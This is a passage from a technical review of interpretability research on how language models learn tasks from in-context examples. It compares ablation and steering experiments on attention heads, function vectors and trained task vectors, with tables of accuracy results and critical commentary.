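To find out which parts of the model produce the two phases, Yang and colleagues set the outputs of groups of attention heads to zero. They ranked heads by how strongly each attends from a token to the one before it, and took the top 10% as previous-token heads. For induction heads, they ranked heads by how strongly each attends from the final colon of the prompt to the answer words in the demonstrations, and again took the top 10%. In Llama 2 70B, each group contains about 512 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside both groups.

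The table gives accuracies averaged over the six datasets.

| Model | All heads | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
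| Gemma 2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |

In Llama 2 70B, removing previous-token heads substantially lowers separability. Removing induction heads leaves separability largely intact but disrupts every measure of alignment. Yang and colleagues infer that previous-token heads, which are concentrated in early layers, help encode what distinguishes one query from another. Induction heads then copy information about the answer words to the last token, which aligns its hidden state with those words.

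The evidence is strongest for Llama 2 13B and the two 70B models, where removing random heads barely lowers performance. In the other four models, removing random heads lowers it by 27 to 38 percentage points, so part of the drop from removing induction heads comes from losing a tenth of the heads, regardless of which ones. Removing induction heads still causes the largest drop in all seven models.

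Previous-token heads are also not specific to learning from examples. When the prompt has no demonstrations, removing these heads from Llama 2 70B still lowers both separability and alignment, while removing induction heads has practically no effect. This is consistent with separability coming largely from how the model processes any text.

Without induction heads, accuracies are near zero, well below what random guessing among the labels would give, so the models must have either mostly stopped answering with the permitted words or consistently chosen the wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether these heads also help choose between "positive" and "negative".

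If induction heads only copied words from the prompt, they would be no use when the correct answer is missing from the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues tested this with the names of famous people and six possible professions, using four demonstrations that never included the query's profession. Llama 2 70B was right 57.78% of the time. Without induction heads its accuracy fell to 37.78%, and without previous-token heads to 1.11%. The induction heads therefore contributed something other than the correct word itself. They may have favoured profession words in general, as a demonstration with "actor" could make "singer" more likely. In smaller models the loss from removing induction heads was often much larger, and in Llama 2 13B removing either group reduced accuracy to zero. (The test set had only 90 names.)

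Yang and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the induction heads and added the result at layer 30 of Llama 2 70B, using prompts without demonstrations. This improved accuracy substantially, much as a function vector does, which raises the question of whether the same heads produce both effects.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tried to separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B. They identified induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, a test close to the original definition by Olsson and colleagues. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average instead of zero. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when they kept the 2% of heads that contribute most to function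 vectors, removing induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

The two results are compatible because they concern different groups of heads. A head that attends to the demonstrations' answers in a real prompt may copy those words, or it may use them to convey the task in some other form. Yang and colleagues' ranking would count both kinds as induction heads, since it depends only on where a head attends, not on what it adds to the hidden state.

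## Which attention heads identify the possible answers, and which choose among them?

A model that classifies film reviews can fail by answering with a word that isn't a permitted label or by choosing the wrong label. Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in the demonstrations. They tested GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) on 16 classification datasets.

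In one condition, they drew each demonstration's label at random from the permitted ones, which left the model with only task recognition. In symbols, its answer then doesn't depend on the pairing:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y$ is its label, and each $(x_i, y_i)$ is a demonstration. To test task learning, they used another condition in which they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt, and removed any wording that revealed the task.

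With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same whatever the model's size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large models improved steeply. OPT 66B and the largest GPT-3 needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with ordinary, correct labels. Pan and colleagues concede that this improvement could still be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to a concept from its training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

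In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang and colleagues use "task recognition" in the narrower sense, to mean only identifying the permitted answers. They looked for heads that promote the permitted answers (label-set heads) and heads that favour the correct answer over the other permitted ones (mapping heads). Pan and colleagues count prior knowledge about sentiment as part of recognition, but here it would show up in the mapping heads.

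### Scoring heads by what they write

Both scores use a head's output $a$ at the last token. Let $\mathbb{Y}$ be the set of labels and $P_{\mathbb{Y}}$ the projection onto the label subspace, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the span of the labels' unembedding vectors. The label-set score is the length of that part:

$$s_{\mathrm{set}} = \lVert P_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a \rVert_2$$

The mapping score compares the correct label $y^*$ with the wrong ones:

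$$s_{\mathrm{map}} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*} \; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a \rVert_2}$$

The numerator is how much the head raises the correct label's logit above the average of the other labels' logits. Dividing by the label-set score removes the effect of size, so a head that writes very little into the label subspace can still score highly if what it writes points toward the correct label.

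Suppose hidden states have three entries, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 1, 0) for "positive" and (1, −1, 0) for "negative". The label subspace consists of the first two entries. A head that writes (3, 0, 0) adds 3 to both logits, so its label-set score is 3 and its mapping score is 0. If the review is positive, a head that writes (0, 0.5, 4) has a label-set score of only 0.5 but a mapping score of 2, the highest possible with these vectors. A head that writes (0, 0, 5) has a label-set score of 0, although later layers could still use what it wrote in the third entry.

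An older method, direct logit attribution, measures either how much a head raises the labels' logits in total or its effect on the correct label's logit alone. When Yang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, most of the heads it identified as mapping heads raised the logits of every label. They had expected that removing real mapping heads would leave the model guessing among the labels, but removing these heads did not.

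The new label-set score also has faults. It ignores sign, so a head that writes (−3, 0, 0) also scores 3, even though it pushes both labels down. This could matter in practice because *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads that make up function vectors into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which work against it. The paper studies two rule tasks with binary answers in Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

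The label-set score also depends on the size of a head's output. Yang and colleagues describe label-set heads as concentrating their output in the label subspace, but the outputs (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 40) would get the same score if the third coordinate lies outside that subspace. If heads in later layers produce larger outputs, the score will favour them for that reason alone. The outputs of the heads they selected did have high cosine similarity with the label subspace, which partly addresses this concern.

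### Removing each kind of head

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, with eight demonstrations per prompt. They used the six datasets from the previous section and MR, another set of film reviews. For each dataset, they scored the heads on 50 prompts and took the top 3% for each kind, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B unless another model is named.

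Accuracy alone can't distinguish a wrong label from a word outside the label set, so they also measured how often the answer was a permitted label. With all heads in place, this was nearly 100% of the time. Removing the label-set heads cut it to about 20%, and accuracy also dropped sharply. Removing the mapping heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points but the share of permitted answers by only about 10. Without the mapping heads, accuracy moved towards 40.48%, the average that guessing among the labels would give on these datasets. The pattern held for cut-offs from 1% to 10%, and the other models showed similar effects.

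The first result follows partly from how the label-set heads were chosen. They write along the answer words' unembedding vectors, so removing them must change those words' logits. The size of the drop is still informative, because the other 97% of heads could have compensated but did not.

These results leave open whether label-set heads also help choose the answer. If only 20% of answers are permitted labels, accuracy can be at most 20%, even if the model can still distinguish good reviews from bad ones. There is better evidence that a model can lose its mapping heads without much effect on whether it answers with a permitted label.

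### Scrambled texts and new labels

Changing the demonstrations gives another way to test whether the two kinds of head work independently. Yang and colleagues first scrambled the characters in the demonstration texts, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI", and left the labels alone. Nobody could learn a mapping from such texts, but the label set was still visible. Removing mapping heads now made hardly any difference, while removing label-set heads did as much damage as before. (If scrambling had already reduced the model to guessing, removing the heads that choose could not do much more harm.)

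They then restored the texts and replaced the labels with digits, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". Removing the original label-set heads had little effect, but removing the original mapping heads lowered accuracy about as much as it had with ordinary labels. So the mapping heads seem to do something that is still needed when the answer words change. The model must have used other heads to identify the digits as the possible answers.

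This is hard to reconcile with another of their results. In the three Llama models, removing the label-set heads found on SST-2, where the labels are "positive" and "negative", reduced both accuracy and the share of permitted answers almost to zero on RTE, where the labels are "true" and "false". This suggests that the heads are not specific to particular words, but if they worked for any set of labels, removing them should also have mattered for digits. Perhaps models handle digits and ordinary words with different heads, but the experiments do not test this.

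Mapping heads differ much more from task to task than label-set heads do. In one experiment, each query combined two tasks, so that "Germany, quick" called for "Berlin, slow". Yang and colleagues scored every head separately for the capital task and the antonym task. The rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.84 for label-set scores and 0.30 for mapping scores. Removing one task's label-set heads also damaged performance on the other task, but removing its mapping heads barely affected the other task.

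They conclude that a shared group of heads keeps track of all the possible answers. However, the scores may exaggerate how much the tasks share, because a head with a large output tends to have a large projection onto any subspace. For antonyms, the label set included every adjective in the dataset, so the subspace could have had very many dimensions.

Label-set heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels, while mapping heads attend mostly to the query. Mapping heads therefore probably use either a rule that earlier layers have already moved to the query's tokens or associations learned in training, rather than reading the rule directly from the demonstrations.

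### Adding the heads' outputs to a prompt without demonstrations

To test each group of heads separately, Yang and colleagues built a vector from each by summing its heads' average outputs at the last token, as is done for function vectors. They added each vector halfway through the network (layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B) on prompts without demonstrations. For classification, the vector from label-set heads brought accuracy close to its level with demonstrations, while the vector from mapping heads helped much less.

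We expect the mapping heads to do badly in this test even if they are essential in an ordinary run, because their output favours "positive" for some queries and "negative" for others, and averaging over queries cancels most of that out. The label-set heads do something similar for every query, so averaging preserves their contribution.

In the two Qwen models, the vectors from both groups worked about equally well. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' accuracy without demonstrations, which was above 20% and higher than in the other models. Such models need less help recognising the label set.

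The order reversed when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment. A language model rated the reviews from 0 to 10, and the vector from mapping heads raised the ratings most in Llama 3 8B. It also did better than the other vectors on book reviews written by people, with sentiment labels as varied as "captivating" and "anticlimactic". In Yi 34B, however, adding vectors made the film reviews worse.

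Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that mapping heads convey the link between a requested sentiment and a suitable text. A simpler explanation may be that the gain came largely from getting the model to write reviews at all. The raters' instructions covered both whether the text was a film review and whether it had the right sentiment. In a published sample, the model with neither demonstrations nor a vector produced a list of questions such as "What is the purpose of this review?", while the model with the mapping heads' vector wrote an actual review. Every prompt already stated the sentiment, so the vector did not need to supply it.

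### Choosing before recognising

The table gives the average layer of the top 3% of heads of each kind, with relative depth in brackets. The induction heads are again those that attend most to the demonstrations' labels.

| Model | Layers | Mapping heads | Induction heads | Label-set heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 16.89 (0.53) | 16.69 (0.52) | 26.22 (0.82) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16.85 (0.53) | 16.67 (0.52) | 26.07 (0.81) |
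| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 14.51 (0.52) | 15.69 (0.56) | 23.04 (0.82) |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 19.06 (0.68) | 18.57 (0.66) | 24.87 (0.89) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46.26 (0.72) | 44.08 (0.69) | 56.80 (0.89) |
| Yi 34B | 60 | 36.64 (0.61) | 38.16 (0.64) | 47.21 (0.79) |

In every model, the label-set heads are well into the last third of the network, 6 to 11 layers after the mapping heads. The model therefore seems to choose an answer before it has identified the options, which looks paradoxical.

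Yang and colleagues resolve the paradox by noting that they define both functions by their effects on logits, and these effects can occur in either order. A middle layer can widen the gap between "positive" and "negative" while both still score far below the highest-scoring words in the vocabulary, and a later layer can then raise them together. Using the logit lens, they found that the correct label's lead over the wrong labels starts near zero and becomes positive after only a few layers. The best-scoring label stays far behind the best-scoring word outside the label set until much later.

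This explains the order, though the two thresholds are not equally hard to reach. The correct label leads the other labels if it scores even slightly higher than its one to five rivals, but a label ranks first overall only if it scores higher than every other token in Llama 3's vocabulary of more than 100,000. Some of the early lead may also not come from the demonstrations, since an experiment by Choraria and colleagues suggests that even without demonstrations, Llama 3 8B's hidden states already distinguish positive from negative reviews along the direction of the answer words.

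### What the label-set score would miss

Injection and masking suggest that the model represents the task in the early-to-middle layers, but the label-set heads are in late layers. One possible explanation is that earlier heads carry the task in a form unrelated to the answer words. The head that wrote (0, 0, 5) in the example has a label-set score of 0, even if later layers depend on it heavily. Similarly, a head at layer 14 could specify "classify by sentiment" in an abstract code and not appear in the ranking.

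Yang and colleagues argue that the label subspace captures more than the particular words in the prompt. They took 18 sentiment words, including "favourable", "delightful" and "terrible", and projected each word's unembedding vector onto the span of the other 17. In all six models, these projections were longer than projections onto the span of 17 random tokens. This is good evidence that the unembedding vectors of related words share directions. But the label subspace for SST-2 comes from only two words, and the test doesn't show that two words span most of what the whole group has in common.

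A more direct test selected heads using the original SST-2 labels, then changed the labels to "favourable" and "unfavourable". Removing the top 10% of label-set heads still did considerable damage. In every model except Qwen2.5 32B, it did more damage than removing heads chosen by direct logit attribution. The score therefore seems to generalise to synonyms of the labels. It may not detect an abstract task code, which need not resemble any of the possible answers.

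*Steerable but Not Decodable* gives evidence that such codes exist. Some of its vectors make the model perform a task with over 90% accuracy, yet produce only incoherent lists of tokens when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The answers become readable with the logit lens only at layers 28 to 32, more than 20 layers above the best layer for adding the vectors. These vectors come from whole hidden states, so they don't show which heads wrote the code.

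A task code that is readable as words may consist of words that describe the task rather than answer words. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes "lexical task heads", whose outputs decode to a description of the task, such as "capital city", and "retrieval heads", whose outputs decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". It proposes that the lexical task heads determine which attribute the retrieval heads look up. A score based on the span of city names could easily miss heads whose outputs decode to "capital city".

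*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) more directly separates supplying a rule from producing the answer. The task was to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. Without demonstrations, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy was 1% on ABA and 11% on ABB. Adding a function vector at layer 12 raised accuracy to 86% and 89%, but with nine retrieval heads removed, adding the same vector gave only 13% and 29%. The rule was present in the hidden state, but without those heads the model usually could not turn it into an answer.

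Yang and colleagues' two scores also leave out anything a head writes at earlier tokens. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces an important step to about twenty middle-layer heads that read each demonstration's sentence and write its class into the hidden state of its label. Other heads then work like induction heads, but match on class instead of a repeated word. A head that finds labels of the right class both identifies a possible answer and helps choose it, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

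The depth of the label-set heads is therefore good evidence of where attention heads write the answer words most strongly, but it is only weak evidence of where the model infers the task.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

A head's function-vector score, Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect, doesn't have this limitation, because it includes the effect of an abstract code that later layers turn into an answer. Yin and Steinhardt compared this score with an induction score, based on repeated random tokens, in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models.

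Induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, and function-vector heads were slightly deeper. Yang and colleagues found their label-set heads much deeper, and they present this as a partial challenge to the earlier finding. But the two results concern different things, because a causal score can pick out heads whose output needs further processing, while the label-set score picks out heads that write answer words directly. If middle-layer heads convey the task in a form other than answer words, we would expect the causal score to pick out heads in lower layers, as it does.

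Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, although Yang and colleagues cite them as having found a strong overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are correlated, though. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

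Because of this correlation, Yin and Steinhardt left the top heads of one kind in place when they removed heads of the other kind in the experiments described in the previous section. Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy on the 19 test tasks, none of which they had used to identify those heads.

Induction heads matter more on the measure of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads did more harm on this measure than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in three other models. So the early evidence for induction heads and the later evidence for function-vector heads partly concern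 different abilities.

Function-vector heads may nevertheless develop from induction heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop a more effective mechanism, but allow that a function-vector head might combine induction with something else. Function-vector heads with low induction scores are also important, which is evidence against the second explanation.

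Yang and colleagues link induction heads mainly to label-set recognition. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing label-set heads, and the top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for label-set recognition but only the top 50% for mapping. But they define induction heads by attention to the demonstrations' labels, and label-set heads attend to those labels too, so some overlap is unsurprising. The overlap is also far from complete. In Llama 3 8B, the average induction head is nearly ten layers earlier than the average label-set head, and the heads that belong to both groups are mostly in deeper layers.

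### Concept vectors

A head can affect the answer without representing the task in a general way. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) looked for heads that represent a relation such as "antonym" regardless of how the prompt presents it. The study used seven relations, each in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs involving another language, and multiple-choice questions. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

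For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with a 1 for pairs that share a relation and a 0 for all others. A head scores higher when prompts that share a relation, such as antonyms, produce similar outputs regardless of format. Summing the outputs of the top-scoring heads gives a concept vector. For comparison, they built function vectors from the heads whose causal effects, averaged over all three formats, were largest.

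The ten heads ranked highest by each method were almost entirely different. The two top-ten lists shared one head in Llama 3.1 8B and none in the other models. Longer lists overlapped more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. To test how this affected the model's answers, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English-to-French translations, then added antonym vectors to steer the model back to antonyms. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to the first token of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet" before steering. The table shows which token's probability rose most and by how many percentage points.

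| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector conveyed the format along with the relation, including the bracket that begins a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector had a similar effect whatever its source. But concept vectors were usually weaker than function vectors when the formats matched, and they did almost nothing in prompts without demonstrations. They seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

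Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models form abstract representations of these relations but mostly rely on other heads to perform the tasks. To check whether their causal test had favoured format-specific heads, they repeated it in Llama 3.1 70B, moving head outputs between formats. None of the top five concept heads was among the top five causal heads for any of the six combinations of formats. But in the two combinations where the receiving prompt was multiple choice, even the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by only 1 or 2 points, so those two results provide little evidence. The method for finding concept heads requires a head to represent all seven relations, so it could miss heads that specialise in one.

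The purpose of the concept heads is still unclear. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that they may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, or that they may be a backup that the model doesn't normally need.

Despite these differences, both kinds of head score highest on average in similar layers. A researcher looking for the most general representation of a task would therefore report about the same depth as one looking for the heads that produce the answer, even though they would be studying different parts of the model.

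## Is steering toward the answer words separate from inferring the task?

By the middle layers, hidden states usually contain enough information to identify the task. Somewhere in the middle or late layers, they also turn toward the unembedding vectors of the possible answers. These could be separate processes or two stages of the same process.

On the two-process view, the model works out the task in one step and favours the right answer words in another, so either can happen without the other. For example, a model's states could represent "classify by sentiment" while "positive" and "negative" still have low scores. On the one-process view, the model builds a single representation of the task, and later layers gradually rewrite it in terms of the answer words, so the states' late alignment with those words is the same task information in a new form.

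If inferring the task and steering toward the answer words are separate processes, some interventions should change the task but not the answer words, and others should do the reverse. If they are a single process, changing the task should always change the answer words too. Most injection experiments don't test this, because they only check whether the right word ranks first, and on some tasks a vector can achieve that without conveying a rule.

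### What a fixed vector can do at the last layer

Suppose we add the same vector $v$ to the last token's hidden state after the final layer, whatever the query. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logits become

$$W_U(h + v) = W_U h + W_U v$$

The extra term does not depend on $h$, so every query gets the same change in its logits. (This argument is not taken from a paper, but it follows directly from the logit formula. The final normalisation in Llama models doesn't alter the conclusion. Its fixed multipliers can count as part of $W_U$, and dividing the whole state by its size can't change which word ranks first.)

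Here is what the same change can do for two film reviews, one favourable and one not, if $v$ adds 3 to the logits of both labels:

| Review | Logits of "the", "positive", "negative" | Top word | Logits after adding $v$ | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 5, 3, 2 | "the" | 5, 6, 5 | "positive" |
| Unfavourable | 5, 1.5, 2.5 | "the" | 5, 4.5, 5.5 | "negative" |

Accuracy rises from 0 to 100%, although $v$ contains no information about how to tell the reviews apart. In each state, the correct label already scored 1 higher than the other, and $v$ raises both labels above "the" without changing that difference.

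The same trick doesn't work for antonyms, where each input needs a different answer. Suppose that, without demonstrations, the model tends to repeat its input. For the query "hot", the logit of "hot" is 4 and the logit of "cold" is 2. For the query "cold", the two values are swapped. Adding 3 to the logit of "cold" for both queries gives the right answer for "hot", but the model still answers "cold" with "cold".

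No other fixed vector would do better. Let $z_a(b)$ be the logit of word $a$ for the query $b$, and let $s_a$ be the amount that the vector adds to it. Getting both answers right requires

$$z_{\text{cold}}(\text{hot}) + s_{\text{cold}} > z_{\text{hot}}(\text{hot}) + s_{\text{hot}}$$

$$z_{\text{hot}}(\text{cold}) + s_{\text{hot}} > z_{\text{cold}}(\text{cold}) + s_{\text{cold}}$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels everything that the vector contributes:

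$$[z_{\text{cold}}(\text{hot}) - z_{\text{hot}}(\text{hot})] + [z_{\text{hot}}(\text{cold}) - z_{\text{cold}}(\text{cold})] > 0$$

The vector can therefore succeed only if the states already favour the antonyms on balance. In this example the left-hand side is −4.

In a related argument, Todd and colleagues note that a single function vector produces antonyms in both directions, and conclude that it must trigger a computation rather than act as a fixed offset between word embeddings. A fixed offset $v$ between the embeddings $w$ and $w'$ of two antonyms would have to satisfy both $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$, which is possible only if $v$ is zero.

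The limit applies strictly only after the final layer. If a vector is added earlier, later layers can combine it with the query, so its effect on the logits can differ between queries. A vector that makes the model produce antonyms when added at a middle layer probably contains some information about the task, whereas one that improves sentiment classification may only have raised the logits of the two labels.

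### Vectors trained by gradient descent

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang and colleagues did not take a vector from a run with demonstrations. They added a vector $\theta$ to the hidden state in prompts without demonstrations, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the correct answer. For antonyms they used 240 words for training, 160 to decide when to stop, and another 400 for testing.

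Three of their seven tasks came from Todd's set (capitals, antonyms, and giving the first letter of a word as a capital). The other four were the classification datasets SST-2, TREC, SNLI and RTE. They compared the trained vectors with function vectors and with a variant of Hendel's vector, the difference between the last token's states with and without demonstrations. The table gives each vector's average accuracy over the seven tasks when added halfway through the network.

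| Model | Layer | Difference of states | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 31.69% | 33.28% | 76.26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 of 28 | 42.61% | 19.54% | 78.65% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 | 38.26% | 51.81% | 82.54% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 of 40 | 27.67% | 41.59% | 80.33% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vector did slightly better than eight demonstrations, which gave just under 80%. In Llama 3 70B it reached 78.18%, compared with 81.93% for demonstrations.

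So the layers above the middle can use a much better vector than the ones researchers extract. But these results don't show that a model forms such a vector when it reads demonstrations. Gradient descent was run on dozens or hundreds of labelled examples and could have found any vector that raised accuracy, including one that simply promotes the labels.

At the middle layer, trained vectors do seem to work through later computation. When Yang and colleagues trained and added the vector at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, Llama 3.1 8B still averaged 78.39%, while the extracted vectors managed only 2 to 3%. In a film review, the fourth token usually comes long before the end, so the vector can affect the answer only if attention heads in later layers carry its influence forward. (This did not work as well in every model. Qwen2.5 32B dropped from 75.59% to 36.04%.)

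They also estimated the outputs of all the later attention heads in response to $\theta$, and injected the sum of those outputs instead of $\theta$. This restored much of the gain in Llama 3.1 8B and in four of the seven other models. Adding the original $\theta$ to the final hidden state as well made almost no difference, which suggests that a middle-layer vector has little direct effect on the logits.

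Another test used questions offering a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one, such as one donut now or two in an hour. With a trained vector at the middle layer, models chose the immediate reward more consistently than with demonstrations, as rated by a language model. The options differed from question to question, so the vector had no fixed set of labels to promote, although words like "now" could recur.

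In late layers, trained vectors still work to some extent, while extracted ones don't. Yang and colleagues argue that this challenges the idea that layers beyond a certain depth can no longer use a task vector. A simpler explanation, based on the fixed-vector argument, may be that training at a late layer finds a vector that makes the label words more likely.

Yang and colleagues average each layer's accuracy over all seven tasks, so these results can't settle whether late success is confined to classification. If a late vector scored 80% on each of the four classification tasks and nothing on the other three, the average would still be 46%. In a different experiment, they trained many vectors together, at five positions and many layers, and average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 51.39% because of lower accuracy on capitals, first letters and antonyms. The vectors may have been promoting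 a fixed set of labels, which wouldn't help with capitals or antonyms, but Yang and colleagues' own explanation, that so many vectors overfit these simple tasks, is just as plausible.

### How an early vector comes to favour the answer words

The best evidence for the one-process view comes from following trained vectors through the later layers. Yang and colleagues compared vectors added at layers 8 and 24 of Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2. The hidden states aligned with the labels' unembedding vectors immediately after injection at layer 24, but took several more layers to align after injection at layer 8.

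The early and late vectors can also decode to different tokens. In Llama 3 8B, multiplying the layer-8 vector by the unembedding matrix gives fragments such as "tring" and "bart", while the layer-24 vector gives "positive" and "negative". The change from one behaviour to the other happens between layers 18 and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B (a relative depth of about 0.6). At roughly the same depth in ordinary runs, hidden states begin to align more with the labels when the prompt includes demonstrations than when it doesn't. But in Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, neither early nor late vectors decode to the labels.

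To describe what happens in between, Yang and colleagues fitted a matrix $W_l$ that predicts how a vector $\theta_l$ added at layer $l$ changes the final hidden state:

$$\theta_l W_l \approx h_L' - h_L$$

Here $h_L'$ and $h_L$ are the final states with and without the vector, written as rows. The matrix is then factored as $W_l = Q_l \Sigma_l$, where $Q_l$ rotates a vector and $\Sigma_l$ stretches it by different amounts along different directions.

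For example, suppose that the first of a vector's two entries is its component in the direction of the answer words. An early vector (0, 2) has no such component, but a quarter turn makes it (2, 0), and stretching it by a factor of 1.5 then makes it (3, 0). A late vector might already be (2, 0), so the stretch alone would make it (3, 0).

The fitted matrices show a similar pattern. For early vectors, the rotation $Q_l$ alone greatly increases alignment with the labels, and the rotated vectors decode to words related to the task. For later vectors, $Q_l$ changes the direction less and less, so the matrix's remaining effect is mostly scaling. Yang and colleagues conclude that vectors at all depths work by the same mechanism.

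Part of this result was inevitable, because any vector that improves accuracy must make the correct words more likely by the last layer. Its effect there therefore has to align with those words, whatever the vector represented at layer 8. The fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because Yang and colleagues used no more than 1,000 prompts to fit $W_l$, which has nearly 17 million entries for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

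A more serious limitation is that $W_l$ doesn't depend on the query. If the formula were exactly right, a vector added at layer 8 would change the final state by the same amount for every query, just like a vector added after the last layer. It could make both "positive" and "negative" more likely, but it could not produce a different antonym for each input. Adding a single vector at an early or middle layer does produce antonyms, so the linear description must leave out something essential for that task. Yang and colleagues tested it only on SST-2.

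One of their checks supports this reading. They used $W_l$ and the two labels' unembedding vectors to build a new vector designed to raise "positive" and "negative" together. It matched the trained vector's accuracy at most layers. On SST-2, then, raising both labels seems to be enough, and the choice between them can come from which label each state already favors. This agrees with the SST-2 result of Choraria and colleagues, who also added the same vector to every query.

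The rotation result explains how later layers turn an unreadable vector into a push toward two particular words, but it does not show that task representations in general turn into answer words this way.

Yang and colleagues also found that trained vectors for different tasks mostly point in different directions, but those for SNLI and RTE are moderately similar. They attribute this similarity to the labels both tasks use, "true" and "false". However, both tasks also ask whether one statement follows from another, so the similarity could equally come from the task. It would be better to compare unrelated tasks with the same labels.

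### Can a list of answer words replace a function vector?

If a function vector only made possible answers more likely, we should be able to rebuild it from those answers. Todd and colleagues first decoded their function vectors with the unembedding matrix. The vector for capitals gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the one for plurals gives words such as "cards" and "helmets". The antonym vector gives less direct results, with "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate" among its top words, and the vector for translation into French gives nonsense.

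They then discarded the function vector and kept only the probabilities of its top $k$ words, $Q_k$. Starting from these, they searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

$$\hat{v}_k = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}(Q_k, D(v))$$

$D(v)$ is the distribution over words that $v$ decodes to, and CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch. The table gives the accuracy on prompts without demonstrations when they used the rebuilt vectors as function vectors. (The model is presumably GPT-J, which they used for most of their detailed tests.)

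| Task | Original function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
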